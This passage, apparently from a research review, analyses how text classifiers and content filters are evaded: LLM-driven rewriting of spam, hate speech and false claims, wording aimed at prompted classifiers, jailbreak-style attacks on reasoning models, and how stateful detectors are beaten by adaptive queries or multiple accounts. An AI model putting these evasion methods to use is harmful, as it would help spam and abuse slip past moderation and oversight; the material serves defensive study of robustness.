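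Replacing so much of the text can also change its true class. In one published example, the original sentence places two people in Enron's office of the chairman, while the altered version places them only in the same group at Enron. If the office was the sensitive detail, the new label is correct.

Na and colleagues had four people classify 50 original and altered pairs from each of two datasets. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 82% on sensitive information and from 97% to 94% on spam. But Na and colleagues describe the pairs as randomly selected and don't say that every altered text had fooled the classifier. At a success rate of 5.1%, a random sample of 50 spam messages would contain two or three evasions.

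Neither study tests a substitute trained for a different task from the target's, and Na and colleagues list the need to know that task as a limitation. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They trained a RoBERTa substitute to judge political claims from their wording, then used it to attack fact-checking systems that look up evidence before deciding. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against three modern systems.

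That figure probably understates what transfer can do. Each attack was limited to ten queries, apparently including those to the substitute, which a real attacker could query freely. But more queries to the substitute would solve only part of the problem, because a substitute that doesn't retrieve evidence can't show how an edit will affect the target's retrieval.

### Rewriting by a language model

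Someone who has no substitute model and can't program can ask a chatbot to paraphrase a text, but must accept a large edit and check that the meaning is unchanged. The published methods automate both the requests and the check.

In PromptAttack, an early version of this approach, the target model wrote the texts meant to fool it. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, gave GPT-3.5 a text and its true label, and asked for a version that kept the meaning but would receive a different label. Each request included one of nine instructions for changing letters, words or whole sentences. A filter rejected versions with a low BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. It also rejected letter or word edits that affected more than 15% of the words.

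With nine versions of each text to try, PromptAttack flipped GPT-3.5's label on 75.2% of film-review sentences and on an average of 48.3% of texts across six test sets. No single instruction averaged more than 17%, so most of the success came from having nine tries.

The easiest way to get a different label is to change the opinion the text expresses, and BERTScore may not detect this. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project a complete success with one calling it a complete failure, and got a BERTScore of 0.96 out of 1.

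When Sultana and colleagues repeated PromptAttack in 2025, it flipped at most 1.15% of labels from GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, even without the filter. Better models may explain only part of this low rate. The new test used spam, hate speech, severely toxic comments and blatantly false claims, which probably lie further from the decision boundary than many film reviews.

#### Several requests instead of one

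Sultana and colleagues replaced the fixed instructions with a chain of four requests to a language model. The model lists likely reasons for the label, turns them into instructions, rewrites the text, and rates the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The chain repeats for up to eight rounds if the label hasn't changed or the rating is too low. The attacker sees only the target's label.

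The last column below shows how many of the texts that fooled GPT-4o also fooled a classifier not used in the attack.

| Texts | GPT-4o against itself | GPT-4o against Llama-3-70B | Transfer to a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 53.1% | 86.3% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 47.8% | 99.3% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
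| False political claims | 65.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% |

GPT-4o did about as well against Llama-3-70B as against itself, except on toxic comments. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model the operator uses.

A simpler version of the attack leaves out the reasons and tells the rewriting model only whether its last attempt worked and was similar enough to the original. This is closer to what a person with a chatbot could do. It flipped GPT-4o's label on only 25.3% of spam text messages, about half the full chain's rate, but came within five points of the full chain on the other four datasets. It cost 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for the full chain.

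In many of these flips, however, the new label may be correct. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that hateful and toxic texts had often become milder, spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some false claims had become fictional scenarios. This would also explain the high transfer rates, because a text that is no longer hateful should pass any good classifier.

The automatic similarity rating evidently missed such changes. When Llama-3-70B rewrote hate speech, it rated the results an average of 7.7 out of 10 for similarity, while a separate program that compares sentences gave them an average cosine similarity of 0.10. That program isn't reliable either, since it gave the success and failure sentences a score of 0.82.

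Sultana and colleagues don't report what share of the rewrites kept their class. The 81% that Asthana and colleagues found for abusive comments doesn't apply to the rewrites, because it comes from attacks that changed only some of the letters and words in a comment.

#### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

Bethany and colleagues set stricter conditions for a successful rewrite. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts to rewrite each of 500 political claims so that the classifier would accept a false claim as true or reject a true one as false. A second GPT-4o model revised the instructions after each failure. The table compares this method with a version that kept the instructions fixed.

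| Fact-checking system | Fixed instructions | Revised after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 97.0% |

On the first three systems, which use language models and web search, learning from failures added 4 to 10 points. Most of the success came from repeated rewriting alone, and 60% to 75% of it came within the first four attempts.

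ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, often answered "not enough information" when given reworded claims. Bethany and colleagues counted that answer as wrong, so ClaimBuster's 97% doesn't mean that it accepted nearly every false claim. Whether an undecided case counts as evasion depends on what the operator does with it, as with the phishing pages that a detector queued for human review.

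A rewrite counted as successful only if it passed two automatic similarity tests, a GPT-4o check that the core claim was unchanged, and a check on grammar and readability. Three people rated 200 pairs of claims to help set the similarity thresholds. Their agreement on meaning was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed about whether two claims meant the same thing.

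Nobody rated the rewrites that changed the systems' classifications. These rewrites tended to be more hedged than the originals, and a hedged claim can be true when the blunt version is false. Some of the new classifications may therefore be correct despite the four checks.

The rewrites were large edits that lengthened claims from an average of 103 characters to about 150. Against the three modern systems, the average character edit distance was 83 to 86. When Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify each rewrite before the fact-checking system read it, success against those systems fell by 48% to 65%. Much of the effect evidently came from the style of the rewrites, although simplification may also have removed some of the hedging.

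### Wording addressed to the classifier

A prompted classifier reads its input as language, so statements a text makes about itself can influence the label. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 95.3% without any queries. It also proposes a combination of changes to the operator's prompt that greatly reduces these rates while lowering accuracy by less than 5%.

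### What the attacker needs instead of queries

The methods with measured costs or set-ups compare as follows.

| Method | Submissions per text | Size of the edit | Preparation | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | Up to 10 | Up to 15% of words | Four classifiers trained for the task | About 21 to 245 seconds on a graphics processor |
| Q-FAKER | 1 | About half the text | GPT-2 and labelled texts for the same task | One new half written by GPT-2 |
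| Sultana and colleagues' chain | One per round, for up to 8 rounds | No fixed limit | Software linking requests to a language model | 7 cents with GPT-4o |
| Bethany and colleagues' rewriting | Up to 10 | Most of the text | Software linking requests and checks | 30 to 50 cents, 45 to 90 seconds |

Substitute models take the most preparation. The attacker must guess the operator's task, find labelled examples and train at least one model, which makes little sense for a single blocked post. A spammer can reuse the same substitutes for every message, and submitting each text only once gives the operator no series of near-identical attempts to notice. But at Q-FAKER's 0.7% success rate on one of the spam datasets, the spammer would need about 140 different messages for each one that got through.

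When a language model does the rewriting, the writer needs much less skill. Someone with one post can ask for a paraphrase without any special software. Because they know what the post was meant to say, they can also reject versions that lose its meaning, a check that automated methods do badly. Published success rates would fall if such versions were rejected, though no one has measured by how much. They would probably fall further for someone who gives up after two or three attempts.

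An attacker can add wording addressed to the classifier without using a substitute model or rewriting the whole text. This does not work against a fine-tuned classifier, and the attacker may not know whether the operator runs one.

The counts of ten or fewer also leave out the queries that researchers used to develop the methods. Bethany and colleagues compared three settings for how much the rewrites should vary, using 50 claims set aside for this. At up to ten queries per claim for each setting, the comparison may have taken as many as 1,500 queries before the main experiment began. Liu and colleagues likewise chose their limits on edits after seeing how different values performed against BERT. Someone who copies the published settings benefits from those queries without making them, as long as the new target behaves like the ones tested.

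## How the type and size of the classifier change the cost

Most of the edit and query counts so far come from BERT or its close relatives. Rules on edits differ too much between papers to tell whether a newer model is harder to evade by comparing one paper's results on BERT with another's on the newer model. Even on BERT alone, LeapAttack scored 94% in one study and 38% in another. Studies that ran the same attack, with the same query budget, against several classifiers give better evidence.

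### One model, prompted and fine-tuned

Liang and colleagues ran PivotAttack against eight classifiers with 100 queries per text. Two of the classifiers were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, one prompted and the other fine-tuned on labelled examples. When the task was to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of questions against the prompted version and 46.2% against the fine-tuned one. On Yelp reviews, which have two classes, it succeeded on 16.1% and 3.9% respectively.

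These figures make the prompted version look two to four times as easy to evade. But it put only 23.7% of the unaltered Yahoo questions under the right topic, even though its prompt included sample questions with answers. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded texts that a classifier got wrong before the attack. If they counted those texts as successes, the attack's real success rate on correctly labelled texts is

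(s − e) / (1 − e),

where *s* is the published success rate and *e* is the error rate on unaltered texts. For the prompted model on Yahoo questions, this gives (0.935 − 0.763) / 0.237, or about 73%. The last two columns below apply the formula to all five datasets.

| Texts | Accuracy before the attack, prompted / fine-tuned | Published success, prompted | Published success, fine-tuned | Adjusted success, prompted | Adjusted success, fine-tuned |
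|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 23.7% / 64.0% | 93.5% | 46.2% | 73% | 16% |
| Yelp business reviews | 89.0% / 98.3% | 16.1% | 3.9% | 6% | 2% |
| Amazon product reviews | 88.5% / 97.1% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 79.7% / 97.0% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 30% | 30% |
| SST-2 sentences | 85.3% / 95.8% | 52.6% | 29.6% | 44% | 27% |

On this reading, the prompted model gets 763 of every 1,000 Yahoo questions wrong without an attack, and the attack adds 172 errors. The fine-tuned model starts with 360 errors, and the attack adds 102. Mistakes made without an attack would therefore account for about 40 of the 47 points between the two published figures. The attack still flips a much larger share of the prompted model's correct answers than of the fine-tuned model's, probably because a model with 24% accuracy on ten topics is often right by a narrow margin. On Rotten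 Tomatoes sentences, the gap between the two versions disappears.

The published figures fit this reading but don't prove it. For all eight attacks and all eight classifiers in the study, the attack's success rate is higher than the classifier's error rate on unaltered text. Gemma 3, another small prompted model, got 80.4% of the Yahoo questions wrong before any attack, and the eight attacks succeeded against it between 82.8% and 88.7% of the time.

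The edit rates are harder to reconcile with this adjustment. TextHacker's successful attacks against the prompted Qwen model on Yahoo changed 4.0% of the words on average. If 82% of those successes had needed no edits and the average included them, the rest would have changed about 22% of the words, more than twice the usual cap. The average may leave out the unedited texts, or the attack may have tried to change whatever label the model first gave, right or wrong, in which case the adjustment doesn't apply. Either way, the 93.5% success rate is not a usable estimate of how hard it is to evade a prompted classifier, and no operator would deploy one that mislabels three out of four questions.

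The comparison between BERT and the fine-tuned Qwen model is more useful, since both are accurate enough to deploy on reviews. Qwen has more than ten times as many parameters as BERT and was harder to fool on all three datasets. PivotAttack flipped BERT's label on 9.7% of business reviews and Qwen's on 3.9%. The figures were 47.5% and 32.1% on Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and 30.6% and 29.6% on SST-2 sentences, so the attack still succeeded against Qwen on about three in ten short texts.

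### Ten topics or two opinions

Yahoo questions and business reviews are similar in length, averaging 151 and 133 words. Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 39.7% of the questions but only 9.7% of the reviews. Removing BERT's ordinary errors with the same formula leaves 24% and 6%, so differences in BERT's accuracy don't explain the gap.

A classifier with more classes may be easier to evade with few edits. With two classes, the attacker has only one decision boundary to cross. With ten, the attacker can move the text into any of nine wrong classes and needs to reach only the nearest. A question about who should pay for a sister's wedding could plausibly belong under family, finance or society, so it may lie close to several boundaries. Suppose, for illustration, that the permitted edits have a 5% chance of crossing each boundary, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds 5%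 of the time with one boundary and 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of the time with nine. Real boundary crossings aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller.

Having more classes doesn't always make a classifier easier to evade. In Guo and colleagues' results, label-only attacks limited to 100 queries flipped BERT's label on 93.6% of film-review sentences, which have two classes, but on only 78.0% of news stories, which have four. The news stories are about twice as long as the film-review sentences, but length doesn't fully explain the difference, because two-class business reviews are longer still and flipped more often than news stories at 200 queries (97.1% against 86.0%). The overlap between classes probably matters more than their number. A sports report, for example, contains team names, scores and other words that all point to sport.

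### Chat models under the same attack

Guo and colleagues also ran LBA and three other label-only attacks against prompted chat models, using their smallest query budgets. The table shows LBA's results, with the average share of changed words converted into a word count for a text of average length.

| Classifier | Film-review sentences flipped, 50 queries | Words changed out of 20 | Business reviews flipped, 200 queries | Words changed out of 152 |
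|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 2.8 | 97.1% | 12 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 89.6% | 3.0 | 63.1% | 20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 2.3 | 74.7% | 15 |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7% | 4.0 | 50.7% | 34 |

On short reviews, the two chat models with 7 billion parameters were about as easy to fool as BERT, and Vicuna was slightly easier. GPT-4o resisted more often, and fooling it took about one more changed word per sentence. On long reviews, all three chat models were much harder to fool than BERT. Replacing 34 words in a 152-word review is no longer a small edit, and a reader would probably notice.

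The success rates in this table depend only on the random synonym swaps that begin every label-only attack in the study, so they are weak evidence about LBA itself. The fall from 97.1% to 50.7% therefore reflects how much random swapping a long review can undergo before the classifier changes its label. One strong opinion left intact may be enough for a large model to keep the right label.

It's unclear which model produced the last row. The tables list the model as GPT-4o, but the paper's text gives "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", and "tts" normally stands for text-to-speech. A text-to-speech model would be an odd choice for sorting reviews, so the name may be a mistake for GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. Those two differ in size and price, so the row can't be used to judge how well either resists evasion.

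Guo and colleagues also had a model they call GPT-4o classify the business reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT. It classified 94.7% of them correctly, compared with 98.4% of the originals. But an attack that queried the newer model directly flipped half its labels. An operator who tests a new classifier only with texts altered to fool an older one will overestimate how well it resists attack.

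### Size without other changes

BERT and GPT-4o differ in size, training data, design and how operators use them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) isolated size as far as possible. They used ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They gave each model a classification head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task, with tasks that included judging film reviews and recognising spam.

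The study's main attack needs the classifier's weights. It uses gradients to choose ten tokens that push the classifier towards the wrong label, then adds them to the end of a text. The added tokens are gibberish, but the original text stays intact, so a person would still put it in the same class. The study counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, which removes the ambiguity in the Yahoo figures.

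On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much harder to fool, with the attack flipping nearly every label from the smallest model and under 20% from the largest. On spam, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that asked which of two words is longer. The Qwen models showed some benefit from size on film reviews and none on spam. High accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't guarantee resistance, since even the smallest Pythia model correctly classified 98% of ordinary spam and legitimate email.

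The closest measure to a query count in this study is the number of rounds an attack needs. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to fool, while Qwen models took similar numbers of rounds regardless of size. The attacker also needs more computation per round for larger models, but this wouldn't hinder someone querying a live service, because the operator pays for the computation.

Size helped more reliably once training included attacked texts. Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked texts per round, and on several tasks the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same resistance, but they used more computation. They were also more resistant than small models when the attack's added tokens appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end. The training did not reliably protect models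 of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

The attacker kept an advantage at every model size tested. When the operator doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep a 2% success rate. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest, extrapolating from models of at most 12 billion parameters, that it could eventually reverse.

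These attacks add text without changing the original words, so the results may not hold for attacks that use typos or synonyms. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), which Howe and colleagues cite, found that larger models were somewhat more robust to word substitution. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no steady trend in reward models, a related kind of model that scores how good a chatbot's answer is. It tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that inserted whole sentences worked better as size increased.

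### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and an operator can make it write more of them without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts or the length of the hostile text.

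On tasks with one clear right answer, more reasoning usually made the model much harder to attack. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while an attacker added text to the prompt to make it give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some of these tests, the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

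More reasoning helped little against attacks when the rule was unclear. In some tests, the attacking program tried to get information that OpenAI's policies restrict, and human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy. Within a few attempts, the program usually found a phrasing that made it acceptable, or at least arguably acceptable, to answer. If the same is true of classifiers, reasoning should help more with a plainly hostile film review that contains a few odd synonyms than with a review whose author sounds undecided.

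Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview by hand without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. At each of five reasoning levels, they collected 20 successful prompts and counted the attempts. They then tried the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other levels.

People needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success with the least reasoning, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 with the most. The share of prompts from other levels that worked fell as reasoning increased, from 36% at the lowest level to between 30% and 20% at the middle three and 19% at the highest.

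Human effort about doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest, from 11.0 to 22.6, but hardly differed among the three middle levels. Each level had only 20 successes. If the attempts were independent, the gap between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. These people were trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, which is a different task from changing a label, so their counts can't be compared with the 10.9 queries that people needed for a film review.

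The experiment closest to evasion used images. With more reasoning, a version of o1 that can read images became better at labelling pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different company's model. It also improved on the unaltered pictures, so some of the gain came from better accuracy in general. None of the tests tried to change how a text was classified by editing a few words.

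Two later papers narrow the claim. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as Qwen3 also benefit from longer reasoning, but that more reasoning makes models less robust if the attacker can access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks fairly well, so a weak classifier may gain little from it.

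Few operators can afford to run a reasoning model on every text. OpenAI and DoorDash both run small, fast models first and send only part of the traffic to a large one. A text that the small model wrongly classifies as irrelevant or harmless never reaches the large one, so results on small fine-tuned classifiers still apply to the first stage. OpenAI's first stage checks whether a text is about a subject such as biology. Changing that classification with a few edits may be harder than changing a classification of tone.

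### No count for the newest models

As of October 2026, searches find no study that counts the edits and queries needed to flip a label from a leading model released in 2026. The nearest recent result is for GPT-5, which was released in 2025. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite maths problems with three degrees of disguise, then tested how two OpenAI models classified them.

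| Disguise | GPT-5-Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | 93% | 98% |
| Changed structure | 64% | 98% |
| Changed genre | 34% | 64% |

The rewrites were large and weren't adjusted in response to the classifier's answers, so the results don't show how many edits or queries an attack needs. They do show that a mild test can hide a difference between models. The gap between the two is five points when only the wording changes, but 34 points when the structure changes. GPT-5's 98% on reworded problems is a good sign for operators, but an attacker who kept revising each problem after seeing the label might succeed considerably more often.

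### Labels that change by themselves

A fine-tuned classifier with a classification head normally computes the same scores each time it receives the same text. A prompted model often samples its answer from the probabilities it computes, so it can give the same text different labels. Near the decision boundary, a random change of label can look like a successful evasion.

Take a film review that a prompted model labels "negative" 60% of the time and "positive" the rest. Someone submits it five times, each time with a small edit that has no effect on those odds. The chance of seeing "positive" at least once is

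1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

The attacker will almost certainly think that one of the edits worked. If they submit that version again, it has a 60% chance of coming back negative.

Whether this is a real success depends on how the operator uses the label. If the filter checks each post only once, a single passing label is enough, even if it came by chance, and the writer could have got it by resubmitting the original, which would take 2.5 tries on average. If the filter checks the post again later, the label may change. For a researcher, this is a measurement error, because the search counts an edit that had no effect as a success.

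The size of the problem depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the odds of 60 to 40 apply at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.1 gives

0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.983.

The model now outputs "negative" 98.3% of the time, and the chance of a stray "positive" in five tries falls from 92% to about 8%. That chance rises again in longer searches. Even if the model labels a review negative 99% of the time, submitting it 50 times has a 39% chance of producing at least one "positive".

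Guo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for Llama 2 and Vicuna but give no setting for the model they call GPT-4o. They don't report resubmitting the flipped texts to any of the models. Some of the 72% of film-review sentences that flipped may therefore have done so by chance, and the published figures don't show how many. Zaremba and colleagues instead sampled several answers to each prompt and reported the share in which the attack succeeded.

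A study of evasion could check for lucky flips by submitting both the flipped text and the original five more times. If the edit had no effect on the review that the classifier labels positive 40% of the time, the probability of five more "positive" answers in a row would be only 1%. The check uses ten queries per text, a fifth of a 50-query budget. The software must send each repeat to the model, but the TextAttack library reuses stored answers by default, which would make a lucky flip look perfectly stable.

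## What the operator can do

An attacker needs queries, feedback, and edits that readers will tolerate. The operator can restrict queries with rate limits and detectors of repeated submissions, and reduce feedback by hiding scores or delaying verdicts. It can also try to make small edits useless through further training and mathematical proofs. Each measure has drawbacks for honest users or the operator, and none works against every kind of attacker.

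### Hidden scores and rate limits

The easiest measure is to return the label without a confidence score. TextFooler then can't rank words by importance, but attacks that need only the label still work. Hiding scores may hinder people more than programs, though neither experiment on evasion by hand included a group that saw only labels.

A rate limit caps how many texts a user can submit. At 50 queries per text, TextFooler flipped only 14% of review sentences, but the label-only attacks flipped 90.7%. The limit would have to be much lower to stop the label-only attacks, and a limit of ten posts a day would also block forum members who post more than that on unrelated topics. To avoid this, the operator can count only submissions that resemble one another toward the limit.

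### How stateful detection works

Most classifiers classify each text without regard to earlier ones, but stateful detection keeps a record of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built such a detector for an image classifier that returns only labels (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019).

1. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns each submitted image into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes these lists similar for images that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
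2. The detector stores the list in a history of that user's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar entries in the history and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack. The operator can then ban the account and clear its history.

The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images if a user submitted them in random order. Storing 256 numbers instead of the whole image saves space and reduces the privacy risk of keeping what people submit.

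Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against this system, but they were detected many times. One used an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other used 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, the attack with fewer queries needs nearly 300 accounts to produce one altered image.

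Those 50 neighbours also mean the detector can't flag a search of 50 queries or fewer. That matters little for attacks on images, which often take thousands of queries, but LBA needed only 50 to flip the label of most short film reviews. A version for text would have to flag a search after far fewer queries.

The detector would also need a different way to measure similarity. One simple option is to compare runs of three consecutive words. A 20-word sentence has 18 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the versions still share 15. If the detector treats texts as similar when they share at least half their runs, it will link versions that differ by up to three words. Four well-separated changes can leave only six shared runs, too few for a match, and a full paraphrase may share none. An encoder that compares meaning could link paraphrases, but it might also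 link unrelated people who post the same opinion about the same film.

The operator can also monitor the classifier's scores, even if users never see them. A defence called Boundary Detection flags queries whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that detection at this point may come too late, because the attacker is already close to success and could switch to another account or a substitute model. Its method instead looks for patterns in how the scores change from one query to the next, which appear earlier in an attack. In a text filter, for example, a "toxic" score might fall from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.82 over three versions of a post. But someone sincerely toning down a rude comment would produce the same pattern.

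### A threshold of 20 similar texts

Suppose an operator answers an account's first 19 similar versions of a text and blocks the account when it submits the 20th. The table applies this rule to average query counts from experiments on film reviews.

| Search | Average queries | Result | Accounts needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypoAttack on BERT | 381 | Blocked | 21 |
| BERTAttack on BERT | 135 | Blocked | 8 |
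| A person, when successful | 10.9 | Missed | 1 |
| ChecklistAttack on BERT | 2.2 | Missed | 1 |

The rule stops the typical 135-query search after about a seventh of its queries. It doesn't catch the typical human attacker, and it has no effect on an attack that stops after two versions. These are averages, so some BERTAttack searches would finish before reaching the limit and some people would reach it. The detector also can't catch a text that someone perfected on a substitute model and submitted once, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own system.

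Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch the average successful person, and lowering it to 2 would catch ChecklistAttack. But a threshold of 2 would also flag anyone who corrected a typo and reposted. Some services even ask users to revise and resubmit. For example, a writer who follows Wikipedia's Tone Check advice submits a series of similar texts whose scores gradually improve.

A winning defence in a malware-evasion contest, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), reduces such false alarms by storing only the files that the classifier has labelled malicious. Repeated submissions of a harmless file then match nothing in the history. On a forum, this would spare people who edit posts that were never blocked, but not people whose harmless posts the filter blocked by mistake, who have the best reason to reword and try again.

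No threshold entirely avoids the trade-off between catching attack queries and raising false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries stateful detectors, which compare new queries with earlier ones, can catch at a given false alarm rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that comparing a new query with individual earlier queries is unstable, because harmless queries can be very similar by coincidence.

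### Several accounts

If the operator keeps a separate query history for each account, an attacker can spread one search over several accounts. A 135-query search needs eight accounts, which may cost less than the labour of evading by hand, especially if the service requires only an email address. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account takes some money or effort, such as supplying a valid credit card or phone number, and their defence is weaker when accounts are easier to open.

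*Blacklight* (2020) and *MalProtect* (2023) compare each query with a stored history of all users' queries. Blacklight rejects similar queries without banning anyone. It compares short fingerprints of the queries, which saves time when the history covers a whole service. The operator must also decide how long to keep the history. Blacklight empties it about once a day, while MalProtect drops the oldest queries as new ones arrive.

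Pooling queries across accounts is riskier for text than for malware files or photographs. Thousands of people may post the same joke, song lyric or campaign letter within an hour, each with a small change. To a pooled detector, this looks like one attacker with thousands of accounts. The operator could exempt common texts, but that would also exempt spam posted in bulk.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

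Blacklight stopped every standard attack in its original tests. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then tested Blacklight and three similar detectors against attacks that adjust to the defence. When a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. The adapted attacks use this to keep later queries different enough to pass.

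The standard attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. But on every image and malware dataset tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% or more of the time against Blacklight, and the same was true for each of the two other detectors that reject queries. The detectors did make the attacks need more queries. For example, one attack on small images needed about 900 queries without a detector and 1,500 with Blacklight. At the prices of commercial services, however, the extra queries cost only $1 to $18.

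The fourth detector, Chen and colleagues' system, bans accounts. Feng and colleagues beat it without disguising their queries, by spreading standard attacks over an average of 2 to 21 accounts. The original tests used hundreds of accounts, but these attacks needed far fewer because they took only 67 to 1,063 queries.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The share of ordinary images it wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would add 7,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million ordinary submissions daily.

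Adapting may be harder with text than with images. An attacker can add different noise to every image without changing what it shows, but each extra word that changes between queries risks changing the meaning. But a language model can write many paraphrases with few words in common, and these results don't show which effect is stronger. They show that a detector's success against unmodified attacks is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who know it is there.

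An operator can keep an attacker from learning which query triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the account. The delay makes a mistaken ban harder for the user to understand and appeal.

### Why blocked queries cost more

A post that goes through usually costs its writer nothing, while a blocked one may lead to a warning or a ban. A plain query count treats them alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separate them:

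cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of each one. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier assigns to the unwanted class, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those.

The eggs in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. An attacker might have 100 versions of an image, ordered from harmless to the one they want to get through. The classifier passes every version up to some unknown point and flags the rest. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds that point in about 7 queries, of which about half are flagged. Testing one version at a time from the harmless end takes about 50 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged.

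Suppose each query counts as 1 and each flagged query adds a penalty of 10. The quick search, with about 7 queries and 3.5 flags, totals about 7 + 35 = 42, and the slow search, with about 50 queries and one flag, totals about 50 + 10 = 60. If the penalty is 100, the totals are about 357 and 150, so the slow search has less than half the total of the quick one even though it makes about seven times as many queries.

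In the standard image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged. Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, including 2.2 against a commercial image filter. One redesigned attack made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to reduce the flagged ones by a factor of at most 1.8, which would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

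Text attacks that start from a blocked post do badly on this measure because every query before the first success is flagged. If a forum suspends an account after three blocked posts and a new account costs $2, a 135-query search would use about 45 accounts and cost $90. A person who succeeds on the 11th try would use four accounts. Someone who wants to keep their only account has to stop after two blocked posts, long before reaching a threshold of 20 similar texts.

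Penalties for blocked posts can stop some attacks that stateful detection misses. They don't stop an attack that succeeds on its first or second try, and they punish honest people whose posts the filter keeps blocking by mistake. They also don't work if the operator offers the same classifier as a paid service for testing texts. The operator of the commercial image filter, for example, expected customers to submit objectionable pictures and charged the same for every query.

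### What a visible verdict is worth

An operator that hides even the label would give the attacker no feedback. An October 2026 study of watermark detectors measures the effect of doing this. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that readers can't notice but a program with the right key can detect. Developers usually keep these detectors private, because someone who wants to hide their use of a language model could otherwise edit a text until the detector no longer recognised the watermark.

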